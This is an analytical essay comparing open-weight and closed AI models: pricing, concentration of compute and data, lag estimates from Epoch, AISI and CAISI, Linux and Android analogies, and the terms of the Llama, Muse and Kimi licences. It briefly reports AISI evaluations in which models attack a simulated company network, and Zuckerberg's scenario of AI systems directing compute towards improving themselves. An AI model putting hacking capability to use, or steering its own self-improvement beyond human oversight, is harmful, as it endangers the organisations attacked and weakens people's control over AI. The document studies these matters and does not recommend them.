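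Since then the shares on OpenRouter have reversed. In a recent snapshot, open-weight models accounted for 69.1 percent of tokens and closed models for 30.9 percent, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. He warns that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy, and its users are developers who can switch models more easily than most. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would still earn most of the revenue, taking about 73 percent of spending, down from 95 percent.

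The price gap between open and closed models now varies a great deal from one model to another. LLMBase's *Muse Spark* page lists one European host's prices for a million output tokens as $0.60 for GLM 5.3 Flash, $1.90 for MiniMax M3 and $18 for Kimi K3. The closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $25 and $30 in July. Kimi K3 is cheaper than either, but it is a very large model, and even with free weights it costs more than four times as much as Meta's closed Muse Spark.

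### Why many buyers still pay more

Nagle and Yue suggest that buyers may stay with closed models because switching is difficult, because they trust a brand, or because they are reluctant to use foreign models, since many of the best open ones are Chinese. Their data don't show how much each reason matters. On OpenRouter, switching takes little technical work because every model uses the same interface, but a company still has to check that its instructions work as well with the new model.

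Buyers may also notice improvements that the tests don't measure. The Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive improvements in the leading closed models "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks." If so, some of the $24.8 billion paid for better work. Suppose the insurer's model writes 100,000 tokens while investigating a complicated claim. That costs $5 at $50 per million tokens and 19 cents at $1.90. If the cheaper model makes one mistake that takes an employee half an hour to find, the employee's time costs more than the $4.81 saved.

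Closed companies also sell more than a model. Another Interconnects article compares the leading laboratories to Apple, which sells an integrated product that is very hard to copy. The author expects open models to produce more value in total, but spread across many companies. Customers who choose open weights may have to combine services from several of them, and some customers will pay extra to avoid that.

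Buyers who want a lower price can sometimes get it without released weights. In July 2026, Meta undercut its rivals with Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, and Zuckerberg called other laboratories' pricing "very extreme." Output from the contributor version of Muse Spark 1.2 costs a third as much as output from the cheapest open model above. Users get a capable model for almost nothing, but Meta learns from what they send and can change the terms at any time.

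## What stays concentrated after the weights are released?

An insurer that runs an open model on its own computers no longer depends on the company that made the model. It still has to buy chips or rent them from a cloud company, and it must wait for someone else to train a better model. Some critics think these dependencies matter more than the one the insurer has escaped.

### The critics' case, layer by layer

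The best-known version of this argument is in *Open (for Business)*, a preprint by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), of Carnegie Mellon University, the Signal Foundation and the AI Now Institute. They developed it into a 2024 Nature article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They agree that open models are useful because outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on them. But they argue that openness alone does not spread power in the industry, because AI also takes expensive resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (preprint, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

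Compute is the hardest of these resources to share, because a data centre can serve only so many people at once, while anyone can copy a file of weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times tally that Tom's Hardware reported. That money also pays for buildings and for computers unrelated to AI, so it is only a rough guide to who owns the world's AI chips, but very few other organisations could spend as much. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also rent computers to others, so an insurer that gives up ChatGPT for an open model may still run it in a Microsoft data centre.

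The largest open models increase this dependence. Four Mac Studios have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, but Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

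Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data private. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases for its September 2026 report, and none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate this problem. Developers also need more data than they used to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that training data per active weight in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

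Widder and colleagues also look at labour, which includes the people who label examples and rate a model's answers as well as the engineers who design and run the training. A download contains the results of this labour, but the insurer would have to hire its own people to repeat it.

Software tools are a less obvious source of power because many of them are free. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both widely used for building neural networks. Widder and colleagues argue that a company gains when outsiders adopt its tools, because their work then fits easily into the company's systems. An engineer who learned PyTorch at university also needs less training to start work at Meta.

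Finally, someone has to bring a model to its users. Mozilla found that 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 percent used open models, so many evidently used both. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* attributes the difference mainly to the work of deploying, managing and governing models. Large software companies already do that work for their customers.

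Supporters of open models accept part of this case. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list benefits that don't require anyone to own a data centre. Open models let more people decide what a model should refuse, make research easier, and reduce the danger that a whole economy relies on one model and its faults. The researchers expect more competition among companies that build on the models, but concede that openness is unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated.

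Open models could also weaken the concentration of compute indirectly, by taking revenue that closed laboratories could otherwise spend on the next generation of data centres. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. But if customers moved that work to open models, much of the money would go to whoever hosts them, and the largest hosts include the same cloud companies.

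### Why the weights don't produce a successor

A programmer with the source code of an ordinary program can often change it and build the next version on a laptop. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out that openness is harder to achieve in AI, partly because the systems and the process of developing them are so complex. The weights are only the output of that process and include no record of the experiments that failed.

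The insurer can fine-tune its copy on claim files to make it better at claims. Making it better at nearly everything would take far more training, on data the insurer doesn't have. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) developers used to train various models, and scores those models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Rough cost of that compute |
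|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | $690 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | $92 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | $6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | $8 million |

The costs in the last column, which are not Epoch's, are based on the assumption that a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. They leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which help explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and it gives none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

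These figures also weaken the critics' case. Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, catching up cost much less than getting there first. An insurer could find $8 million, but it would have much more trouble hiring people who know how to spend it as well as Kimi's developer, Moonshot, did.

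Some of the saving may come from distillation, which here means training on the outputs of the leaders' own models. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the later Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is further behind in the first stage of training than in the next. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation may also explain the model's weaker results in hacking tests. How much Moonshot learned this way is uncertain.

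In his August essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation and wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." But developers can distil a model only if they can see its answers. If a laboratory kept its best model for internal use, which Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous scenario, its rivals could not catch up with it this way.

### How far behind are open models?

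Having to wait for someone else's next model matters less if the wait is short. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the test results. If the open model beat an older leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, they treated the open model as having caught up with that leader.

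This standard favors open models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), which scored 153.5. Kimi would still count as level with Gemini if it scored higher in 5% of recalculations. When the researchers required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

The difference in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI separately found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leaders need about seven months to gain 8 points.

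The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

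The researchers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

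AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests than the short-task result. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. A more serious limit is the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. They came before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still well below the newest leading models in July.

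The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also measured general ability. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and in July it found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking version of Epoch's index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open models' scores on another broad index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached them.

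| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it covers | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of task | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
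| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Part of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown by 29 days. In the last two rows, the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one.

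The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers may run open models through outside hosts, which can make the models look worse than they are. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

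Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks open models can be "superficially quite strong" but generalise less well than closed ones. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the private tests partly support his view. Interconnects objects to the methods of Epoch and CAISI because both test models in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. Including those tools could widen or narrow the gap. Four to eight months seems a safer general estimate than three.

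### Can an older model check the newest one?

In the essay Meta published, Zuckerberg writes that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." Every lag in the table is longer than two months, so if he is right, people who have only open models are at a serious disadvantage against whoever has the newest closed one.

He could fairly answer that he was writing about competition between American and foreign laboratories. A company can win customers with a slightly better product without gaining power over everyone else. A rough calculation supports him, at the present pace of progress. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the landlord's closed AI lawyer can manage twelve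 hours of work, the tenant's open one can manage about seven, which leaves the tenant worse off but might well be enough to win a good case.

The hundredfold gain in efficiency that Zuckerberg fears from a self-improving AI would be a much more dangerous lead. Suppose one laboratory has a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *k* times as much from each unit as everyone else does. It gets more from its compute than all the others combined when *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). The laboratory therefore needs just under 1 percent of the world's compute if *k* is 100, and about 9 percent if *k* is 10.

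Under those conditions, a lag of a few months would mean a very large gap in capability. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every month, a model 4.4 months ahead could handle tasks 21 times as long. thezvi thinks a milder version of this is already happening. He estimates that Kimi K3 is about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, "but the months are denser now," meaning that more progress happens in each one.

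Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more compute, which might make up for an older model, but AISI's test on a simulated network gives a reason to doubt that it would. GLM-5.2 could use up to 100 million tokens in each run, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going, but extra compute doesn't seem to have made up for the weakness.

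Zuckerberg doesn't rely on released models to solve this problem either. He proposes a joint build-up of compute, and he thinks the simplest way to keep a balance would be for several laboratories to achieve self-improvement at around the same time. He also says that any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of compute towards improving itself will fall behind. The laboratories might check one another, but tenants and insurers would mostly be their customers.

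The best reply on behalf of open models is that they limit how long anyone can use a lead. Suppose a laboratory has the only model that can find certain flaws in banking software. If open models are four to seven months behind, every bank will soon be able to run a model that finds the same flaws, and the laboratory can't prevent it. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers can get equally strong open models.

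An older model can also be useful against a newer one. Hugging Face found GLM-5.2 useful in this way, but the attackers had already taken credentials by then.

How much the time limit helps depends on what the leader wants to do. Taking over a market usually takes years, which gives competitors time to respond with their own models. Stealing a rival's secrets might take a weekend, and the thief keeps them after open models catch up. The leader also keeps improving its models, so by the time the tenant gets the AI lawyer that the landlord had in spring, the landlord has a better one.

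The published lags also start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months and an open developer matches it four months after release, the laboratory has been the only one of the two with that capability for seven months. If the laboratory never releases the model, outsiders may not know how far behind they are.

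The short lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish strong models, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. Without the Chinese companies, Raschka's lag in December would have been Amazon's six months instead of Moonshot's three. If the export controls that Zuckerberg supports slow foreign laboratories as he hopes, people who rely on open models will probably wait longer for one that matches the best models.

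## Does the comparison with Linux and Android hold?

Supporters of open weights often point out that closed software companies once seemed just as hard to catch. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg recalled that the big technology companies used to develop their own closed versions of Unix, an operating system for powerful computers, and that it was hard to imagine making such advanced software any other way. Then Linux, a free system whose code anyone could change, overtook the closed versions. He wrote that developers first chose Linux because it was cheap and adaptable, and that it later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He expected AI to develop in a similar way.

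Nvidia's letter of July 2026 opens with programmers in the 1980s who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control over their code. The signatories say that open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems the US military uses. They also cite it as evidence that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese company Alibaba, prefers a comparison with Android, Google's phone operating system. In a September 2025 speech, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates in full, he predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems and said Alibaba wanted its Qwen models to become "the 'Android' of the AI era." He also expected only five or six cloud platforms worldwide to be big enough to run all this AI. Alibaba intends to own one of them and is spending 380 billion yuan ($52 billion)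 over three years on AI infrastructure, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025).

Zuckerberg has used Android as both a model and a warning. In 2024 he called Meta's headset software open "in the sense of Android or Windows," as XR Today's *NVIDIA and Meta CEOs Reveal Bombshell Future of GenAI* reported. Microsoft keeps Windows' code closed, so he evidently meant that many hardware makers could use Meta's system. But in April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Android had become "more and more closed," and worried that other companies would do the same with AI if Meta stopped pushing them to be open. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that supports open-source AI, thinks Zuckerberg himself is "probably running the Google Android play," which means using free software to win the market quickly and then adding parts that Meta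 controls.

Android uses Linux as its core, and in his 2024 letter Zuckerberg counts most of the world's mobile devices among Linux's successes. So companies have built two very different kinds of control on some of the same code.

### How Linux spread control

Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, published the first version of Linux in 1991. Strictly speaking, Linux is a kernel, the central program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among the other programs.

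Programmers write a kernel in source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. If a mistake in Linux keeps making the insurer's office scanners fail, one of the insurer's programmers can find the faulty line, correct it, build a new kernel on an ordinary computer and install it the same day.

In 1992 Torvalds put Linux under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code on the same terms. A company that sells machines with an improved Linux therefore can't easily keep the improvement from its rivals.

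The GPL does not require anyone to send changes back to the main project, but doing so can save work. If the insurer keeps its scanner repair to itself, its programmer must fit the repair into each new version of Linux. If the project's maintainers accept the repair, every later version will include it, and other people will help maintain it.

Linux is a very large shared project. Corbet (2026), writing for the Linux news site LWN, counted 2,141 developers who worked on the version released in February 2026, including 333 first-time contributors. The August version had a record 2,652, according to BayLibre, an engineering company that contributes to Linux.

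Many of these developers work for companies that compete with each other. LWN counted at least 195 employers among the contributors to one 2025 version. Intel's staff made 12 percent of the changes, the most of any company, and staff at its rival AMD made 6 percent. Red Hat and SUSE, which sell competing versions of Linux to businesses, contributed 6.1 and 3.8 percent. If Intel tried to steer Linux towards its own chips, AMD would have the staff and the motive to object. Torvalds makes the final decision on what goes into the main version, but anyone who disagrees can copy the whole project and continue it without him.

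Linux did much less to spread the money. In 2019, IBM paid about $34 billion for Red Hat, which sells support for software that is available for free. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers that run Linux, and they have probably earned far more from it than most of the people who wrote it. The GPL requires only those who distribute the software to publish their changes, so cloud companies can keep private any changes they run only on their own servers.

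Zuckerberg told Patel that if Microsoft, Amazon and Google were going to "turn around and sell our model," they should at least have to talk to Meta first. Llama's licence therefore requires the largest companies to negotiate with Meta, unlike the licence Torvalds chose for Linux, which requires distributors to share their code with everyone.

### How Google kept control of Android

Google publishes Android's core code under the Apache 2.0 licence. As TechRadar's *Google set to reduce the Android source code releases* explains, other developers can use, modify and distribute it without paying Google. A phone maker could therefore use the code without dealing with Google, but its customers would expect the Play Store, where most Android users get their apps. Google owns the Play Store and does not include it in the open code.

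In 2018 the European Commission decided that Google had abused this position to promote its search engine and its Chrome browser. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), a press release on the final appeal, describes three kinds of agreement:

- **Distribution agreements.** A phone maker could get the Play Store only if it also pre-installed Google Search and Chrome.
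- **Anti-fragmentation agreements.** To get the licences for Search and the Play Store, a phone maker had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved.
- **Revenue share agreements.** Google gave phone makers and mobile networks part of its advertising revenue if they did not pre-install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

A company that sells ten phones with Google's apps might want to try its own version of Android on an eleventh. It can use the code for free, but its promise to Google covers every device it sells, so launching the eleventh phone would risk losing the Play Store on the other ten.

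Android's open code was of little value to Huawei without Google's apps. In 2019, US trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying those apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open code, but its phone sales outside China fell steeply, and later restrictions on its chips hurt its phone business further.

According to the Commission, Google made the agreements to protect its dominance in search and the advertising revenue that came with it. Google could afford to give away an operating system because it made its money elsewhere, and the same is true of Meta and its AI models now.

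The Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court threw out the part of the decision about some revenue share agreements and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. Google cannot appeal further in the EU's courts, according to The Next Web's *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* (2026).

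Google had argued that people used its apps because they liked them. The judges accepted that users tend to stay with the apps already on their phones, and found that Google had not shown that preference or quality alone explained their behaviour. They also ruled that regulators do not always have to prove that a practice could shut out an equally efficient competitor. The lawyers Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect this to make similar cases easier to prove in future. But the courts took eight years to settle the matter, and ChatGPT was released about four years into that period.

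### Google's recent changes to Android

Google has since tightened its control over Android without breaking the open licence. It used to do some of its Android development in public. In March 2025 it confirmed that it would do all of this work in private, though it promised to keep releasing the source code, according to Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025).

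Google still updates Android four times a year, but from 2026 it publishes the source code only in the second and fourth quarters, as Android Authority reported. Google says this helps keep the platform stable. Heise's *Android* (2026) points out that independent versions such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS depend on Google's code. Their developers can read and change everything Google publishes, but they have to wait for each release.

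Google is also requiring developers to register their apps. Google's *Android developer verification* set 30 September 2026 as the start date for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google plans to extend the system to the rest of the world in 2027. Hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing a government identity document. Users can still install unregistered apps, but only with a programmer's tool or through a longer procedure with security checks, which Google says are meant to resist scams. The system applies to devices that Google has certified, so Google's power to impose it comes from certification, not from owning the code.

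### Llama and Muse compared with both systems

| | Linux | Android | Llama and Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | All the source code | The core code, but not Google's apps | Billions of numbers with no readable instructions |
| Cost of a new version | A programmer's time | A small team's time, starting from Google's code | Hours on one chip for a small adaptation; millions of dollars or more for a successor |
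| What happens to outsiders' improvements | Maintainers add many of them to the main version | Google decides whether to use them | They mostly stay in separate copies |
| Who decides what comes next | Maintainers, working with developers from many companies | Google | Meta |
| Who controls distribution | No single company | Google, through the Play Store and certification | Hugging Face and cloud companies for the weights; Meta for its own apps and glasses |

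The insurer's programmer could read the line of Linux that broke the scanners. If Muse Spark Open misjudges flood claims, she can test it until she knows when it goes wrong, but she won't find a faulty line among its 816 billion weights. Researchers can trace some of a model's behaviour to particular parts of the network, but their methods are still far from reading source code.

Zuckerberg gave Patel two examples of this difficulty. He said changing the values built into a Chinese model takes more than "a light fine-tune." He also worried that a model with ties to a foreign government might write software with hidden weaknesses that the government's spies could exploit. If people could read weights as they read source code, they could search for both problems directly.

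This weakens the security argument. In the essay on Meta's website, Zuckerberg says open-source systems "have proven more secure" because more people can find weaknesses, strengthen the systems and upgrade to the latest version. Many people can look for weaknesses in an open model and retrain their own copies. But they cannot be sure that fixing one fault leaves everything else unchanged, and the upgrade has to come from a company willing to pay for it.

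Improvements are also much harder to combine. Suppose the insurer spends a month fine-tuning its copy to handle flood claims well, and Meta then publishes a better model with entirely different weights. The insurer's changes won't fit the new model, so it has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing. It can't simply send its work to Meta, because the training examples contain customers' private claims. Developers can sometimes average the weights of several models that started from the same one, but the results are hard to predict. No group of maintainers combines outside improvements to Llama or Muse as Torvalds and his colleagues do for Linux.

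Wu said developers had made more than 170,000 models from Qwen, which suggests that many people find it useful. These are separate models, though, and Alibaba does not say how many of their improvements went into the next version of Qwen. Apache 2.0, the license OpenAI chose for gpt-oss and Google chose for Android, also lets people keep their changes private.

A supporter could reply that the right comparison is with open-source software as a whole, where knowledge spreads in many ways. Zuckerberg told Patel that developers can distil a model that is good at images and one that is good at coding into a third that suits them better than either. Nvidia's letter calls distillation part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Developers also learn from each other's papers and share much of the software used to train and run models. PyTorch, which Meta handed to the Linux Foundation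 in 2022, has readable code and contributors from many companies, so the comparison with Linux fits it well. But a company can train a model with PyTorch and never release the weights.

### Does Meta have the power that Google has?

Meta decides what to build and when outsiders receive it, as Google does with Android. On 10 August 2026, it promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the "coming weeks," according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). By the time Muse Spark Open came out in October, Meta's closed service had moved to version 1.3.

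Patel asked whether Meta might stop building its own models and use other people's open ones. Zuckerberg said it would not want to, because a company can fine-tune an open model but must still accept the design and size its maker chose, which affect speed and running costs. He said Meta gets a level of "control of your own destiny" only by building its own models. Most companies that adopt Llama or Muse could not afford to build their own.

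On the other hand, Meta has nothing like the Play Store to withhold from people who modify its models. A phone maker that leaves Google's version of Android loses the store where its customers get their apps, but if the insurer retrains Muse Spark Open in a way Meta dislikes, the insurer's claims system will work as before. Patel made the related point that developers who have built software around one model can easily switch to another.

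Meta could do with Muse what Google did with Android only if it controlled something that developers need and cannot get elsewhere. WhatsApp or Meta's glasses might become that. If most people came to use AI agents through WhatsApp, and Meta admitted only agents that ran on a version of Muse it had approved, a developer with a modified version would have the weights but no way to reach those customers. Fight for the Future expects something like this but offers no evidence that Meta has begun. The European ruling might help a regulator object, but only if the regulator could first show that Meta dominated a market.

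Android is a closer match than Linux for Llama and Muse, because in both cases one company develops the software in private, publishes what it chooses and earns its money from advertising. Customers can leave Meta more easily than phone makers can leave Google. But GrapheneOS's developers can read the code they depend on, while nobody can read Meta's weights that way.

A full release such as Ai2's OLMo comes closer to Linux than Meta's models do. A programmer can see how Ai2 made the model and propose an improvement, but someone still has to pay for another training run to test it.

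## What control do the licences keep for the company?

Under the GPL, everyone who distributes Linux has the same duties. Meta's Llama licences instead give people different rights depending on how many customers they have, what they use the model for and, since 2024, where they live.

### The terms of Llama 2 to Llama 4

The licence for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, contained what Fortune (2023) called a "little-noticed clause". Any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Users of affiliated companies counted too, so a very large company couldn't avoid the clause by having a small subsidiary download the model. Fortune interpreted the clause as a way to lock out rivals.

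Meta kept the same user threshold for Llama 3.1 and in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, but each licence's test is based on user numbers from the month before that version came out. For Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, that was March 2025. A company that had ten million users that month and has a billion today can still use Llama 4 without asking Meta. So the clause restricts companies that were already enormous, but not a start-up that becomes enormous with Llama's help, at least until it wants the next version.

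The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also banned using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. A developer couldn't, for example, train a competing model on answers written by Llama 3. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, includes this ban in its summary of the Llama 3 licence. Meta dropped the ban in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, which it released alongside Zuckerberg's letter on open source. Since then, anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it has had to start its name with "Llama."

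Products that use Llama must also display the words "Built with Llama." *What Meta builds*, from rgb.ir, points out that the 700-million clause is irrelevant to nearly all its readers, but the naming rules do apply to them.

Users must also follow an acceptable use policy. Llama 4's policy forbids, among many other things, spam, fake reviews, military uses and passing off the model's output as a person's work. The licence incorporates the policy by linking to a web page, so users could dispute whether Meta can bind them to later edits of that page.

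If a user breaks any of these terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also ends for anyone who goes to court claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. A newspaper that used Llama would lose its licence on the day it sued Meta claiming that the model itself copied its articles.

The geographical limit began with Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the right to use these models from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. All the Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the limit covers the whole family. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, the model description in Microsoft's catalogue, adds that the restriction does not apply to end users. A company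 in Munich therefore can't build a product on Llama 4, but it can buy one from an American company.

### The dispute over calling Llama open source

Within days of Llama 2's release, the Open Source Initiative objected that the licence restricted commercial use for some users and banned certain purposes altogether. Both restrictions conflict with the Initiative's definition of open-source software, which does not allow a licence to discriminate against particular people or fields of work. The later exclusion of Europeans conflicts with the same rule.

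Meta answers that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that the old ones don't fit today's models. That is reasonable about training data, where even supporters of open source disagree. But it doesn't meet the objection to its licence terms, which isn't specific to AI. A word processor with a 700-million-user limit and a list of forbidden uses would fail the definition too. Meta could more fairly say that its licence is generous, because almost every developer in the world could use Llama for free. In 2025, however, City AM's *Meta's Llama* called the open-source label "more marketing than movement."

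Meta has since become more careful with its wording, though not consistently. It presents Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model, but in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a team at Meta calls it "a top open source choice for safety," one paragraph after naming Meta's own restrictive licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is also restrictive, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

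### Meta's two licences of 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported. Under that licence, Meta gave up nearly all the control it had kept over Llama. Anyone may sell access to Glimmer, use it to train a competing model, or rename a modified copy. *Optime 30B*, a Hugging Face page for a model called arpecious, still carries Meta's description of Glimmer. Meta's rules for Llama 4 would not allow a copy to use that name.

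Meta says the Muse Model License, which it wrote for the much more capable Muse Spark Open, has "limited commercial terms." According to Financial Express, a business with more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past twelve months, including its affiliates' revenue, must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before it offers the model through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Developers may distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open, which the first Llama licences would have forbidden.

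The new threshold is based on revenue rather than users, which changes which companies Meta can control. Very few firms have 700 million monthly users, and most of those are social networks, phone makers or search companies. Many more firms take in $20 million a year, but the new clause applies only to those that sell access to the model, so its main targets are the hosting companies that might undercut Meta's own service.

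### Kimi K3 and the more permissive licences

Moonshot's first version of this idea was milder. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence, but required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2." In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stef asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list about this requirement, which some people online considered incompatible with the definition of open source. Duan (2025) replied that the wording was full of ambiguity, such as whether a developer who uses Kimi only to clean the data for a different model has "used" it for that model's products.

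In July 2026, Moonshot AI kept the display rule for Kimi K3 and added a rule on "Model as a Service," which it defines as giving others access to a model's inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it or any affiliate runs such a business and the whole group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

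Because of those last words, Meta, which sells access to its own models, would need Moonshot's agreement to put Kimi K3 into Instagram, even if it never resold K3. Moonshot's licence also uses a rolling period, unlike the fixed month in Llama's licences, so a company that starts small can become subject to the restriction as it grows.

Moonshot exempts purely internal use of K3 and use through its own products or a certified partner. A marketplace that only passes requests to other hosts doesn't count as a Model as a Service business. The licence has no acceptable use policy beyond a duty to obey the law, and no clause like Meta's requiring users to delete the model.

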